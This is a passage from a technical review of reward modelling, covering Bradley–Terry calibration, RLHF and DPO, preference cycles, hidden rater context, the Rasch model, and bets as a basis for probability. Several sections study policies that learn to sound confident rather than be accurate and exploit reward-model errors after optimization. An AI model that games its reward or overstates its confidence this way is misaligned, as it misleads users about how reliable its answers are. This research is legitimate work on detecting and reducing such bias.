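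Bradley–Terry assumes a logistic curve. Assuming instead that the differences between raters' biases follow a normal distribution gives an older model by the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Either model can fit a single pair exactly, but they combine pairs differently. When 80% of raters choose A over B and 80% choose B over C, Bradley–Terry predicts that 94% will choose A over C, and Thurstone's model predicts 95%.

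### Single scores and differences

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) objects that reward models of this kind produce relative, uncalibrated scores with no probabilistic interpretation. The objection holds for a single score, because only differences between scores affect the forecasts. But a difference of 1.4 means a forecast probability of 0.80 that a rater will prefer the higher-scoring response, and raters' choices can test that forecast. Fixing a reference response would give every score a probabilistic interpretation. If the reply "I don't know" scores 0, raters should prefer a response that scores 2.0 to it 88% of the time.

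The practical complaint behind the objection is that relative scores provide no threshold for an acceptable response, because two terrible responses can differ by 1.4 just as two excellent ones can. The paper's alternative gives each response a probability distribution over numbered ratings. The forecast probability that A beats B is then the chance that a rating drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's. Bradley–Terry is the special case where ratings are continuous and follow a fixed-width Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve. Because comparisons between responses don't contain information about absolute quality, the developers add labels that mark responses as good, normal or bad.

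### The two layers of RLHF

RLHF has two stages, and only the first, fitting the reward model, scores a forecast. The second trains the policy using the reward model's output as the reward, and never compares the policy's own probabilities with raters' choices.

Those probabilities can therefore differ greatly from the raters' frequencies, even when the reward model is perfect. Halpern and colleagues work out how often the best policy gives response A when it gives either A or B:

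σ((r_A − r_B)/τ + ln(π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)))

Suppose 80% of raters prefer A, so the reward gap is ln 4, and the reference policy gives both responses equally often. The trained policy then chooses A 80% of the time at τ = 1, 94% of the time at τ = 0.5, and all but about one time in a million at τ = 0.1. If the reference policy instead favoured B by ten to one, the trained policy would choose A only 29% of the time at τ = 1. The trained policy reproduces the raters' split only when τ is 1 and the reference policy gives both responses equally often. Halpern and colleagues describe the usual outcome as preference collapse, in which training amplifies the majority's view and reduces the variety of responses. A better-calibrated reward model would not prevent this, because the amplification comes from how the policy uses the score.

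Training also moves the policy towards responses unlike any that raters compared. Good calibration on a test set drawn from the original data is weak evidence that forecasts about these new responses are accurate. Lambert calls the reward signal at best a proxy for the real objective.

### How DPO merges the layers

DPO applies the same log score directly to the policy, replacing the score gap with τ·h, where h is how far training has moved the log-odds of A over B from the reference policy. The forecast probability that a rater will choose A is therefore σ(τ·h). How often the policy produces each response is a separate quantity.

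The forecast of the raters' choice can differ greatly from the policy's own probability of producing A rather than B. If 80% of raters prefer A and τ = 0.1, the best value of h is 13.9, which means the policy has multiplied the odds of A over B by 4¹⁰, or about a million. If it started out neutral between them, it will in practice almost never produce B, yet its forecast is still exactly right at 0.80. Calculating that forecast requires the reference policy and τ as well as the trained policy.

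Such large shifts don't require dramatic changes to the text. A response's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments a model writes one at a time. In a 100-token response, an average increase of 0.14 per token is enough.

In DPO, the same parameters forecast preferences and generate text, so an error in the forecast also changes what the model writes. In ordinary RLHF, developers can test the reward model's forecasts before training a policy on them, and can collect more comparisons if the forecasts are poor. With DPO, they can run this test only after the policy has changed. Unanimous labels are the extreme case, because fitting them exactly would require an infinite reward gap.

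### Preference cycles

Bradley–Terry assigns each response one score, which ties the forecasts for different pairs together. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) shows that in any model based on score differences, the probabilities for two of the pairs among three responses determine the third. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds multiply. If A has a 90% chance of beating B and B has a 90% chance of beating C, the odds are 9 to 1 for each pair, so the model forecasts that A beats C with odds of 81 to 1, or a probability of 98.8%.

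Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 90% of the time. No set of Bradley–Terry scores can fit this cycle. The average penalty is lowest when all three responses have the same score, which gives a forecast of 50% for every pair. If the responses in each pair appear in random order, raters choose the first one half the time, so the forecasts are calibrated overall. But they contain no information about which response raters will prefer. Their Brier score is 0.25, whereas a model with a separate probability for each pair could reach 0.09.

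These forecasts would fail a stricter definition of calibration. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) require the probabilities to match the frequencies for each pair of items separately. The 50% forecast for A against B fails because A wins 90% of the time.

How strong a cycle can be depends on whether individual raters are consistent. Halpern and colleagues analyse which vote shares are possible when every rater has a complete ranking of the responses. A ranking can agree with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the three shares can add up to at most 2. Consistent raters can therefore produce a cycle of 67% on each pair, for instance if a third of them rank the responses ABC, a third BCA and a third CAB. A 90% cycle exceeds the limit, since its shares add up to 2.7. If the same raters judged all the pairs and never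 varied their choices, at least 70% of them would have to make choices that form a cycle, as they might if they judged one pair on accuracy, another on length and the last on tone. Bradley–Terry falls much less short of the best attainable Brier score on a 67% cycle, where it scores 0.25 and the best attainable is 0.22.

Even without a cycle, the links between pairs can magnify small errors. In an example from Xu and Kankanhalli, A beats C 99% of the time and C beats B 2% of the time, which implies that A beats B 67% of the time. If the fitted probability that A beats C is 98.01%, the forecast for A against B falls to 50%. If it is 99.99%, the forecast rises to 99.5% by their formula, although the paper prints 96%. An error of one percentage point on a pair that raters compared can become an error of 17 or 33 points on one they didn't.

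Thies and colleagues found evidence that reducing comparisons to a single score per item can harm calibration. On two real-world ranking datasets, one about films and one about politics, training a separate classifier for each pair of items gave well-calibrated probabilities. Converting those probabilities into one score per item made them poorly calibrated. Separate classifiers were practical because these datasets have a fixed list of items. But nearly every response from a language model is new, so a reward model has to generalize from the response's text.

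### Mixed groups of raters

Disagreement between groups causes a different problem. If 60% of raters always choose A and the other 40% always choose B, a forecast of 0.6 for A is right for the pool but wrong for every individual. Its Brier score is 0.24, while a model given each rater's group could score a perfect 0. Siththaranjan and colleagues call the missing information hidden context, meaning anything that influences a choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the instructions the rater followed or the day of the week.

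They work out what Bradley–Terry learns in this situation. When raters compare all pairs equally often and the fitting includes no regularization, the best scores satisfy the following equation for every response a, where the sums run over all the other responses c and p(a, c) is the share of raters who choose a over c:

Σ σ(r_a − r_c) = Σ p(a, c)

Each response's predicted win total therefore equals its actual total. In the 90% cycle, every response has a total of 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, so the scores are equal. The scores rank the responses by their totals, which is the voting rule called the Borda count.

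Matching the totals doesn't guarantee a good forecast for any particular pair. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. Fitting the scores to these raters gives:

| Comparison | Raters who choose the first | Bradley–Terry forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

The totals in both columns are 1.2 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C, yet every forecast is off by about 18 points. The reward model also ranks B first, although most raters prefer A to B. If raters had compared only A and B, the model would have correctly forecast 60% for that pair. A forecast about two responses can thus depend on which other responses the developers included in the data.

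The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% group pretended to prefer C to B, B's total would fall to 0.8 and C's would rise to 1.0, putting A first with 1.2. A proper scoring rule doesn't remove this incentive, because the reward model's expected score is highest when it accurately forecasts raters' choices, whether or not those choices are honest.

An accurate forecast can still make a harmful reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are in this group, and that reading about the grants loses each of them one unit of utility but gives everyone else ten. Including the information then has an average benefit of 1.2 units. The reward model correctly forecasts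 that 80% of users will prefer the response without it, and a policy trained on the scores learns to leave it out. The paper proves that no method can always rank responses by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The ranking from comparisons does match the ranking by average utility when the hidden context, here the user's income, adds the same kind of noise to every response.

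To detect hidden context, they developed reward models that give each response a distribution of possible utilities instead of one score, and fitted them to the same choices with the same log penalty. They tested these models on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged half the pairs on helpfulness and the other half on harmlessness. In one version, differences between responses explained 63% of the variation in utility after training on the helpfulness half, 53% after training on the harmlessness half, and only 41% after training on both halves without labels to distinguish them.

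The mixture affected how reward models ranked pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a harmful answer out of a chatbot. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer 52% of the time after training on helpfulness, 4% after training on harmlessness and 25% after training on both. The model with distributions did slightly worse, at 32%, when responses were ranked by average utility. The rate fell to 13% when they were ranked by a pessimistic estimate near the bottom of each distribution. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons stayed at 66%, against 68% for the standard model. The pessimistic ranking works because a helpful but harmful answer has a wide distribution, which a single score can't represent.

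### Calibration measured against raters

Developers can check a reward model's forecasts using only comparisons it didn't train on. They group the pairs by predicted probability and count how often raters chose the response the model favoured in each group. One choice per pair is enough, because each group contains many pairs. Researchers at Anthropic ran this kind of check in 2022 on the preference models for their early assistants.

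Finding the true share for a single pair requires several raters. Halpern and colleagues use such data to measure what they call pairwise calibration error, the average squared gap between the forecast for a pair and the share of raters who chose the first response. This measure is stricter than ordinary calibration, and would give the 50% forecasts in the 90% cycle an error of 0.16. The error equals the Brier score minus the part due to disagreement among raters. A small panel adds noise, so with four raters and a true share of 60%, even a perfect forecast has an average measured error of 0.06.

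Their forecaster is an ensemble of reward models. Each member votes for the response it scores higher, and the forecast is the weighted share of votes. They built the ensembles from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, adding one member at a time to correct the remaining error. They tested them on four datasets, where the average share of raters who agreed with the majority ranged from 63% to 84%. In one dataset the raters were themselves reward models. Ensembles of two to four members had a lower error than a single reward model would have even if it always picked the response most raters preferred.

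This standard is easy to beat. When 60% of raters prefer a response, always predicting that response amounts to a forecast of 1 and has a squared error of 0.16. A Bradley–Terry model with a score gap of 0.41 would forecast 0.60 and have no error. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ensembles forecast raters' choices better than ordinary Bradley–Terry probabilities do.

But ensembles can fit patterns that single scores can't. Two members that rank the responses ABC and BCA, with weights of 60% and 40%, would reproduce every share in the table above, and each could train its own policy. Halpern and colleagues prove that about 1/(4ε) members are enough for an error of ε, or 25 members for an error of 0.01, however many raters there are. The members need not correspond to real groups of people, because different mixes of raters can produce the same pairwise shares. If raters split evenly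 on every pair among three responses, half of them might rank the responses ABC and the other half CBA, or all six rankings might be equally common.

Another approach gets more information out of each comparison. A single choice shows which response a rater preferred but not how strongly, so a reward model has to infer the size of the gap from other pairs. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) uses the time a rater took as a clue to that strength, since people often decide faster when their preference is strong. Some raters are faster than others, so the method compares times only within groups, such as one rater's choices. It sorts each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give the faster choices larger score gaps. For a group with only one comparison, the loss is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

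In simulations with known utilities and artificial response times, this method matched Bradley–Terry's performance with 61% to 83% of the data. A control with shuffled times confirmed that the advantage depended on real information in the response times. The researchers also report gains on language-model data, where they used agreement among raters instead of response time.

Thies and colleagues describe the work of Kaufmann and colleagues as producing better-calibrated Bradley–Terry probabilities, but its main measure doesn't test calibration directly. It is the correlation between true and predicted utility differences, ignoring their signs. Doubling every predicted difference would leave the correlation unchanged but turn a forecast of 0.80 into 0.94. A reward model could therefore do very well on this measure and still need its scores rescaled before its probabilities matched raters'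 choices. Kaufmann and colleagues chose the measure because calibration error mixes mistakes about the size of a difference with mistakes about its direction.

### Uses of a calibrated preference probability

Calibration matters when developers average the probabilities, but not when they choose the best of several responses, which requires only their order. To compare two versions of a policy without new raters, developers can sample a response from each on many prompts and average the forecasts. If the new version's response is slightly better every time, with a forecast of 0.55, raters should prefer it in about 55% of comparisons. Counting how often the new version's response scores higher would give 100%.

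Calibrated probabilities can also show where people disagree. One answer will suit nearly everyone when the probability is 0.97, but at 0.55 an assistant might do better to present both. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing users the responses of every policy in an ensemble, or picking the policy that best matches a preference the user has stated. Picking a policy requires more information than the probability, because 0.55 could come from two groups with strong, opposing preferences or from raters who are nearly indifferent.

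The same ambiguity affects decisions about which pairs to send to more raters. A forecast near 0.5 may mean that the reward model has seen too little data or that the pool of raters is split. More choices will move the forecast in the first case but only confirm it in the second.

Decisions under risk also require knowing how strong a preference is. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of choosing between an action that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic and one that is reliably mediocre. A Bradley–Terry gap measures how lopsided the vote is, which can differ from how much the outcome matters to anyone. If 99% of raters prefer a response without a typo and 60% prefer one with a safety warning, the gaps are 4.6 and 0.41. A policy trained on these scores would gain about eleven times as much reward from fixing the typo as from including the warning.

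## When preference probabilities also measure correctness

A Bradley–Terry probability is a forecast of which response a rater will choose, and raters may choose for reasons unrelated to correctness. If they do choose by correctness, their choices are evidence of how likely each response is to be correct. In two idealized cases, a response's Bradley–Terry score is a simple function of its probability of being correct.

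### Independent answers

Suppose two models answer a large set of questions. The first is right with probability p₁ and the second with probability p₂, independently of each other, and whenever exactly one is right, the rater picks it. The first model alone is right with probability p₁(1 − p₂), and the second alone with probability p₂(1 − p₁). On the questions where exactly one is right, the odds that the rater picks the first are therefore

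p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)) = [p₁/(1 − p₁)] / [p₂/(1 − p₂)]

The logarithm of the right-hand side is ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂/(1 − p₂)). This is a difference between two scores, so the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and each model's score is the log-odds that it is right.

If the first model is right with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.5, only the first is right on 40% of questions and only the second on 10%. The first therefore wins 80% of the comparisons decided by correctness. On the remaining 50% of questions, both are right or both are wrong. If the rater chooses at random in these cases, the first model wins 0.40 + 0.25 = 65% of all comparisons.

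When coin tosses settle ties, the general formula is ½ + (p₁ − p₂)/2. It doesn't require independence, because questions that both models get right add the same amount to p₁ and p₂ and cancel in the difference. But it is not a Bradley–Terry model. A third model that is right 20% of the time would lose to the second 65% of the time and to the first 80% of the time, while a Bradley–Terry model would predict 78% for the latter from the two 65% results. A larger risk is that a developer takes 65% to be the first model's share of wins in decided comparisons, and concludes that its odds of being right are 1.9 times the second's when they are 4 times the second's.

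Even with ties removed, the choices show only the ratio of the two models' odds of being right. That ratio is 4 to 1 for models that are right 80% and 50% of the time, and also for models that are right 50% and 20% of the time. Both pairs tie on half the questions, so no number of comparisons would distinguish them. Checking one model against an answer key would give its accuracy, and the other's could then be calculated from the ratio.

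### Answers that exclude each other

Two different names for the South African president can't both be right, so their correctness is not independent. Suppose "Ramaphosa" is right with probability 0.6, "Zuma" with probability 0.2, and some other name otherwise. Given that one of the two is right, it is Ramaphosa with probability

p₁/(p₁ + p₂) = 0.6/0.8 = 0.75

This is again a Bradley–Terry model, now with ln p as the score. If the rater tosses a coin when neither answer is right, the probability falls to 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.70, which matches the general formula.

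*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than a dozen derivations of the model, and one matches this case. It starts from Luce's 1959 rule that removing some options from a list leaves the ratios between the probabilities of choosing the others unchanged. By ordinary conditional probability, the same rule holds for the probabilities that mutually exclusive answers are correct. Ruling out every name except Ramaphosa and Zuma leaves the odds between them at 3 to 1.

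Under Luce's rule, comparisons determine the options' strengths only up to a common factor. If a multiple-choice question has exactly one right answer and raters compare every option, the options' probabilities of being correct must add up to 1, which fixes that factor. Ideal comparisons could therefore recover each option's actual probability. Open-ended questions have no complete list of answers, so the factor remains unknown.

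No single score works for both kinds of pair. Log-odds scores for probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 imply that the first answer wins 86% of the decided comparisons, but if the answers exclude each other, the true figure is 75%. The two scores nearly agree only when both probabilities are small. Real responses may contradict each other, reach the same conclusion by different routes, or make several unrelated claims. A reward model gives each response one score whatever its opponent, so that score can only approximate the right value across these cases.

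### The Rasch model

Psychometricians derived the log-odds case decades ago for a different purpose. In the model that the Danish statistician Georg Rasch published in 1960, the log-odds that a person answers a test item correctly equal the person's ability b minus the item's difficulty d. Suppose someone takes two items and gets exactly one right. The odds that it was the first item are

e^(b − d₁) / e^(b − d₂) = e^(d₂ − d₁)

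The person's ability has cancelled out. Andrich (1978) pointed out in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling* that the resulting equation is the one Bradley and Terry used for paired comparisons. *The Disappearing Beta Trick* (2014) gives a step-by-step version and explains that a person who gets both items right or both wrong provides no information about which is harder.

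We can apply this to language models by swapping the roles, so that two models answer one question. The question's difficulty then cancels, which relaxes the independence assumption. Both models can do worse on hard questions, as long as their successes are independent among questions of equal difficulty and a harder question lowers both models' log-odds of being right by the same amount. For example, if a hard question divides each model's odds of being right by nine, their success probabilities fall from 0.8 and 0.5 to 0.31 and 0.10, but the first model still wins 80% of the decided comparisons. If coin tosses settle the undecided ones, its share of all comparisons falls from 65% to 60%.

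The cancellation reduces the amount of usable data. *The Disappearing Beta Trick* simulates 500 people answering five items with difficulties from −3 to 3. When everyone's ability was 0, the method recovered every difficulty to within 0.04. When everyone's ability was 3.5, only six of the 500 got exactly one of the two easiest items right, and the estimate for the easiest item was off by 0.27. Prompts that nearly all responses get right, or nearly all get wrong, also provide little information about correctness, since most of their comparisons are ties.

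Users also need to know the difficulty that cancelled. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a single Bradley–Terry score is not the probability that a response is correct, and says that applications such as choosing which model should handle a request need an extra calibration layer. The simplest layer would convert a score r into a probability σ(a·r + b), with a and b fitted to answers that a verifier has marked. But under the Rasch derivation, b must differ for each level of difficulty, and comparisons between answers to the same question can't provide it. Using one b for all prompts would tend to make the model overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

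### Rater errors and tastes

Real raters sometimes choose the wrong answer. If they do so 20% of the time when exactly one answer is right, the first model's share of decided comparisons falls from 0.80 to

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

and the score gap falls from 1.39 to 0.75. Someone who knew the error rate could reverse the calculation: (0.68 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.8. Without that knowledge, a reward model can forecast raters perfectly and still understate the difference in correctness. The error rate also puts a ceiling on the forecasts, because even an answer that is certainly right beats one that is certainly wrong only 80% of the time.

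Sun and colleagues assume a milder kind of error, in which raters make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality. If a rater picks the better response with probability σ(β·Δ), where Δ is the true difference in utility, the choices still follow Bradley–Terry and the only change is that the scores are multiplied by β. In their example, where the utilities of responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution, raters label about 67% of pairs correctly when β times the standard deviation is 1, and 84% when it is about 3.2. This assumption is less natural for correctness, because whether a rater notices a wrong answer depends on how visible the mistake is. A proof with one bad step, for example, can look almost the same as a valid one.

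Random errors pull the forecast towards ½ but leave the better model ahead. A taste that raters share can put the worse model ahead, even if they never choose a wrong answer over a right one. Suppose the model that is right 80% of the time hedges, the one that is right 50% of the time sounds confident, and raters settle every tie in favour of the confident answer. The confident model then wins 60% of comparisons: the 10% where it alone is right and the 50% that are ties. The score gap goes from 1.39 in favour of the more accurate model to 0.41 in favour of the other, so the confident tone shifts the gap by 1.79. On the hard question above, where ties make up 65% of comparisons, the less accurate model wins 72% of the time.

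More comparisons would only give a more precise estimate of that 60%. Sun and colleagues prove that the fitted scores converge to the utility behind the raters' choices, and here that utility includes tone.

Andrich describes which of a judge's tastes cancel in a comparison and which don't. Thurstone had observed that a judge in a generous mood rates both of two handwriting samples a little higher. This generosity cancels when the judge compares the samples, just as ability cancels in the Rasch model. A liking for a particular item does not cancel, because it affects only one side of the comparison. Andrich thought such likings were improbable for test items and noted that researchers could check for them. They are much more likely in conversation, where one response can sound more confident than another.

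### Reward models against labelled answers

Whether real reward models track correctness has to be tested, and some benchmarks test it separately from how well the models predict preferences. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, provides 16,038 pairs with human choices and a second set of 2,555 prompts, each with 32 responses that a verifier can check for correctness. A reward model that had learned mainly to reward tone could do well on the first set and badly on the second.

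Thies and colleagues measured calibration against labelled answers. They used RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which each prompt comes with four responses, one of them labelled as correct. To turn a reward model's four scores into probabilities, they used the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options:

P(response i is best) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_1) + e^(r_2) + e^(r_3) + e^(r_4))

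For example, scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 give probabilities of 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. (The paper prints the formula without the exponentials, which would be right only if the scores were strengths rather than logarithms of strengths.) This set-up is close to the ideal cases. If four answers are independently right with different probabilities and exactly one turns out to be right, the chance that it is a given answer is proportional to that answer's odds. Log-odds scores would therefore be perfectly calibrated.

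The researchers tested the Bradley–Terry reward models on the benchmark's leaderboard. They pooled the probabilities for all four responses to every prompt and measured the calibration error against the labels, using ten bins of equal width. Models with lower calibration error tended to be more accurate, and the ranking by calibration correlated most strongly with the overall leaderboard score. The correlation was strong but imperfect, as expected, because doubling every score changes the probabilities but not the order of the responses. By category, it was strongest for safety and for detecting responses that stray from the question, and weakest for maths and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that a small error in either of the last two can make a response completely wrong, so a reward model's confidence is a poorer guide there. If they are right, preference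 scores track correctness least well in maths and precise instruction-following, the areas where verifiers work best.

Adding labels of absolute quality to preference training seems to improve both accuracy and calibration. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* compares three models with 32 billion parameters on the original RewardBench, checking their good, normal and bad ratings against labels that GPT-4o and people verified. The untrained baseline had an accuracy of 69.6% and a calibration error of 26.7%. Training on preferences with the paper's probabilistic method raised accuracy to 81.0% and lowered calibration error to 10.6%. Adding quality labels brought them to 90.9% and 5.2%. However, a comparison of three models isn't enough to determine how much of the improvement in calibration came with the improvement in accuracy.

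Developers can also calibrate score differences after training. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on feedback from ordinary conversations, converts the difference between two scores into a confidence with the formula σ(a·difference + b). It fits a and b on half of a benchmark's pairs and reports a calibration error of only 2.8% on the other half. Both halves come from the same benchmark, so this doesn't test whether the constants hold for other kinds of responses.

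Preference models can also substitute for a verifier. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) presents a reward model that takes a few example comparisons alongside the prompt and adapts its scores to them. In maths, training on these scores led to accuracy more than 2.5 percentage points higher than training on the verifier's marks, possibly because graded scores still separate responses when the verifier gives them all the same mark.

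### A bias towards stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested directly whether reward models favor responses that state high confidence. They took the preferred and rejected responses in RewardBench, added a prompt asking for a confidence from 0 to 10, and appended a random number to each response, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. They then compared reward models' scores for two copies of the same response that differed only in this number. Because both copies give the same answer, the probability that it is correct cancels out of the score gap, leaving only the effect of the stated confidence.

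The reward models clearly favored high stated confidence, whether raters had chosen or rejected the response. When the researchers gave the chosen response low confidence and the rejected one high confidence, the models scored the rejected response higher much more often than they did on the original pairs. A model trained with DPO showed the same bias when used as an implicit reward model. Policies seem to learn this preference. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, models stated a range of confidences before preference training and mostly high ones afterwards.

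Their first remedy trains an existing reward model further on the same kind of altered responses. It trains the model to score the high-confidence copy of a chosen response above the low-confidence copy, and to do the reverse for a rejected response. Their second remedy leaves the reward model unchanged. It removes the stated confidence from the response, scores the rest, and compares that score with a running average of past scores. If the score is above the average, high confidence raises the reward and low confidence lowers it. If the score is below the average, the effects are reversed. For example, if a response scores 2 and this is above the average, a confidence of 0.9 raises its reward to 2.4 and a confidence of 0.1 lowers it to 1.6.

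Leng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with PPO and tested them on six datasets. Ordinary PPO generally raised accuracy but made calibration worse than before training. Models trained with either remedy had lower calibration error than those trained with ordinary PPO, and their stated confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. Compared with ordinary PPO, the first remedy cut Llama's calibration error on grade-school maths by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points. Asking for confidence during training while keeping the original reward model worked less well, which suggests the gain came from correcting the bias.

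Neither remedy uses an answer key, so both treat a preferred or high-scoring response as correct. If both responses in a pair are wrong, the first remedy still teaches the reward model to favour confidence in the one that raters chose. The second also rewards exaggeration, as the linear score does, because its bonus is proportional to the stated confidence. The remedies reduce a bias towards high confidence, but they don't make honest probabilities the best policy.

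### Calibration after optimization

A reward model calibrated on a fixed test set can lose its calibration once a policy trains against it. Favouring high scores alone doesn't cause this. For a single prompt, the ideal policy under a KL penalty reweights each response by e^(r/τ), so responses with equal scores keep their relative proportions. If 90% of the responses at a given score were right before training, 90% are still right afterwards.

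A test can be accurate for the old policy but miss rare responses that become common after training. Suppose nearly all responses to a prompt score 0, but one in 10,000 scores 6 because the reward model misjudges it. A test set of 1,000 responses from the old policy has about a 90% chance of containing none of these. With τ = 0.5, training multiplies their weight by e¹², or about 163,000, so they make up 94% of what the trained policy writes.

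Real training also changes the mix of responses at a given score, since a language model learns general habits and not a separate probability for each response. Suppose that among the responses with a certain high score, nine in ten are careful and right 95% of the time, and one in ten only sounds confident and is right half the time. A response with that score then has about a 90% chance of being right. If the policy learns the confident tone more easily than the careful reasoning, and the proportions reverse, that chance falls to about 55%, even though the reward model and the accuracy of each kind of response haven't changed.

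The PPO results of Leng and colleagues fit this account, but the evidence is indirect because they measured the calibration of the policy's stated confidence, not that of the reward model's scores. Training against a reward model with a known bias toward confidence made the policy's stated confidence less reliable, and correcting the bias reduced this effect.

Hong and colleagues address a related problem, which is that Bradley–Terry training tends to push preference probabilities towards 1. Their reward model outputs a distribution over the preference probability, and a penalty keeps that distribution close to uniform. The penalty weakens as the model is given more example comparisons. By their formula, with a base penalty of 1, the best forecast for a pair is 0.67 after one example and 0.94 after sixteen, whereas ordinary Bradley–Terry training on the same label would have no finite optimal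 score gap. The penalty therefore limits the score gaps learned from training pairs, but the limit depends on the penalty's strength, not on how likely either response is to be right. It also doesn't guarantee accurate scores for new kinds of response.

Other methods lower the reward or discard the response when the reward model is uncertain. They can help with rare responses if several reward models score them differently. A bias toward confident wording is harder to detect this way, because reward models trained on the same raters' choices are likely to share the bias and give similar scores.

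## Attempts at one general form

The reductions so far connect the signals two at a time, but a general form would have to cover all three. The oldest candidate starts from preference and derives probabilities from choices between bets. A newer one, from robotics, treats all human feedback as noisy choice. A third treats every signal as a score for a report.

### Probabilities from choices between bets

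Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage each proposed finding out how probable someone thinks an event is by looking at the bets they accept. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if Cyril Ramaphosa is the South African president and nothing otherwise. For someone who gives this probability x, the expected payoff is

x · £1 + (1 − x) · £0 = £x

Consider a ticket that pays £1 if a particular candidate is president. Someone who buys it at 69p but declines it at 71p has a degree of belief of about 0.70 that the candidate is president. De Finetti showed that such prices must obey the laws of probability if the person is to avoid a certain loss. For example, someone who would pay 70p for this ticket and 40p for one that pays £1 if anyone else is president would spend £1.10 on a pair that always returns £1. The textbook chapter *Probabilism* does the same calculation for a bet on rain.

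This calculation assumes that each extra pound is worth as much as the last. Ramsey avoided the assumption by first finding an event with a probability of ½, a step that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* sets out. Take two prizes with different utilities u₁ and u₂, and suppose someone doesn't mind which prize goes with the event happening and which with its not happening. If the event has probability P, then

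P·u₁ + (1 − P)·u₂ = P·u₂ + (1 − P)·u₁

which holds only if P = ½. Gambles on this event reveal how much the person values other prizes, and those values in turn reveal the probabilities of other events. Savage later derived utilities and probabilities together from a set of axioms about preferences.

In this sense a stated confidence summarizes preferences, because it records which tickets someone would buy. The payoffs of these same tickets add up to the Brier score. But someone can price every ticket consistently and still be badly calibrated, because the bets show only what they believe, and calibration also depends on how often the events happen.

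### When the chooser cares about the event

Ramsey required his ½ event to be "ethically neutral", meaning that the person doesn't care in itself whether it happens. Many events are not like this. Suppose a campaign worker would pay up to 80p for a ticket that pays £1 if their candidate wins, and that money is worth k times as much to them after a win as after a loss. If they give a win probability p, their highest price x satisfies

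x/(1 − x) = k · p/(1 − p)

The left side is 4, but different combinations of belief and utility can produce this value, which is the problem of state-dependent utility. The worker may think a win has a probability of 0.80 and value money equally either way. They may instead think the probability is 0.67 and value money twice as much after a win, or think it is 0.50 and value money four times as much after a win.

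Offering a person more bets doesn't separate their beliefs from their utilities. Tsakas shows that we can replace a belief p with any other belief p′ between 0 and 1 if we multiply the utilities after a win by p/p′ and those after a loss by (1 − p)/(1 − p′). Each probability times its utility stays the same, so the person makes the same choice between any two bets. Savage's theory identifies beliefs only by also assuming that a payoff is worth the same whatever happens.

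Proper scoring rules have the same weakness, because choosing a report amounts to choosing one bet from a menu. If the worker believes a win has probability 0.50 and k is 4, their best report under the Brier score is

kp/(kp + 1 − p) = 0.80

the same as their highest price for the ticket. Paying the score as a chance of a prize removes the effect of risk aversion but not this one.

Tsakas offers a partial remedy. After collecting a report, the experimenter offers a choice between two coin tosses involving a prize and a donation to the candidate's campaign. One toss yields both or neither, and the other yields exactly one of them. The donation makes the candidate more likely to win, so a worker who values the prize more after a win will choose the toss that can yield both. That choice shows that the reported probability was too high, and the opposite choice shows that it was too low, but neither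 shows by how much.

The problem is smaller for a language model in training because the developer decides what each outcome is worth. RLCR adds one point to the Brier score for a correct answer, which doesn't change the stated confidence that maximizes expected reward. But if the Brier penalty were doubled for correct answers only, a model with a 0.7 chance of being correct would maximize its expected reward by stating 0.82.

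A rater's choice between two replies doesn't by itself show whether the rater doubts an answer or fears the consequences if it is wrong. Suppose a rater prefers "I don't know" to a reply that names a drug dose. If the rater considers a wrong dose three times as bad as a correct one is good, this choice is reasonable whenever the dose has less than a 75% chance of being correct. If the two matter equally, it is reasonable only below 50%.

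### Feedback as a noisy choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, work in the other direction and use behaviour to infer what someone wants. They model feedback as a choice c from a set of options C, made with probability

P(c) = e^(β·r(ψ(c))) / Σ e^(β·r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The function ψ, called the grounding, translates an option into something the reward r can score, such as a robot's movements. If an option could lead to several results, the formula uses their average reward. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the option with the highest reward.

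With two responses and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. A score gap of 1.4 gives the higher-scoring response an 80% chance of being chosen at β = 1, 98.5% at β = 3 and 50% at β = 0. As β grows without limit, a choice shows only that no other option had a higher reward. In this limit, a verifier behaves like a preference without noise.

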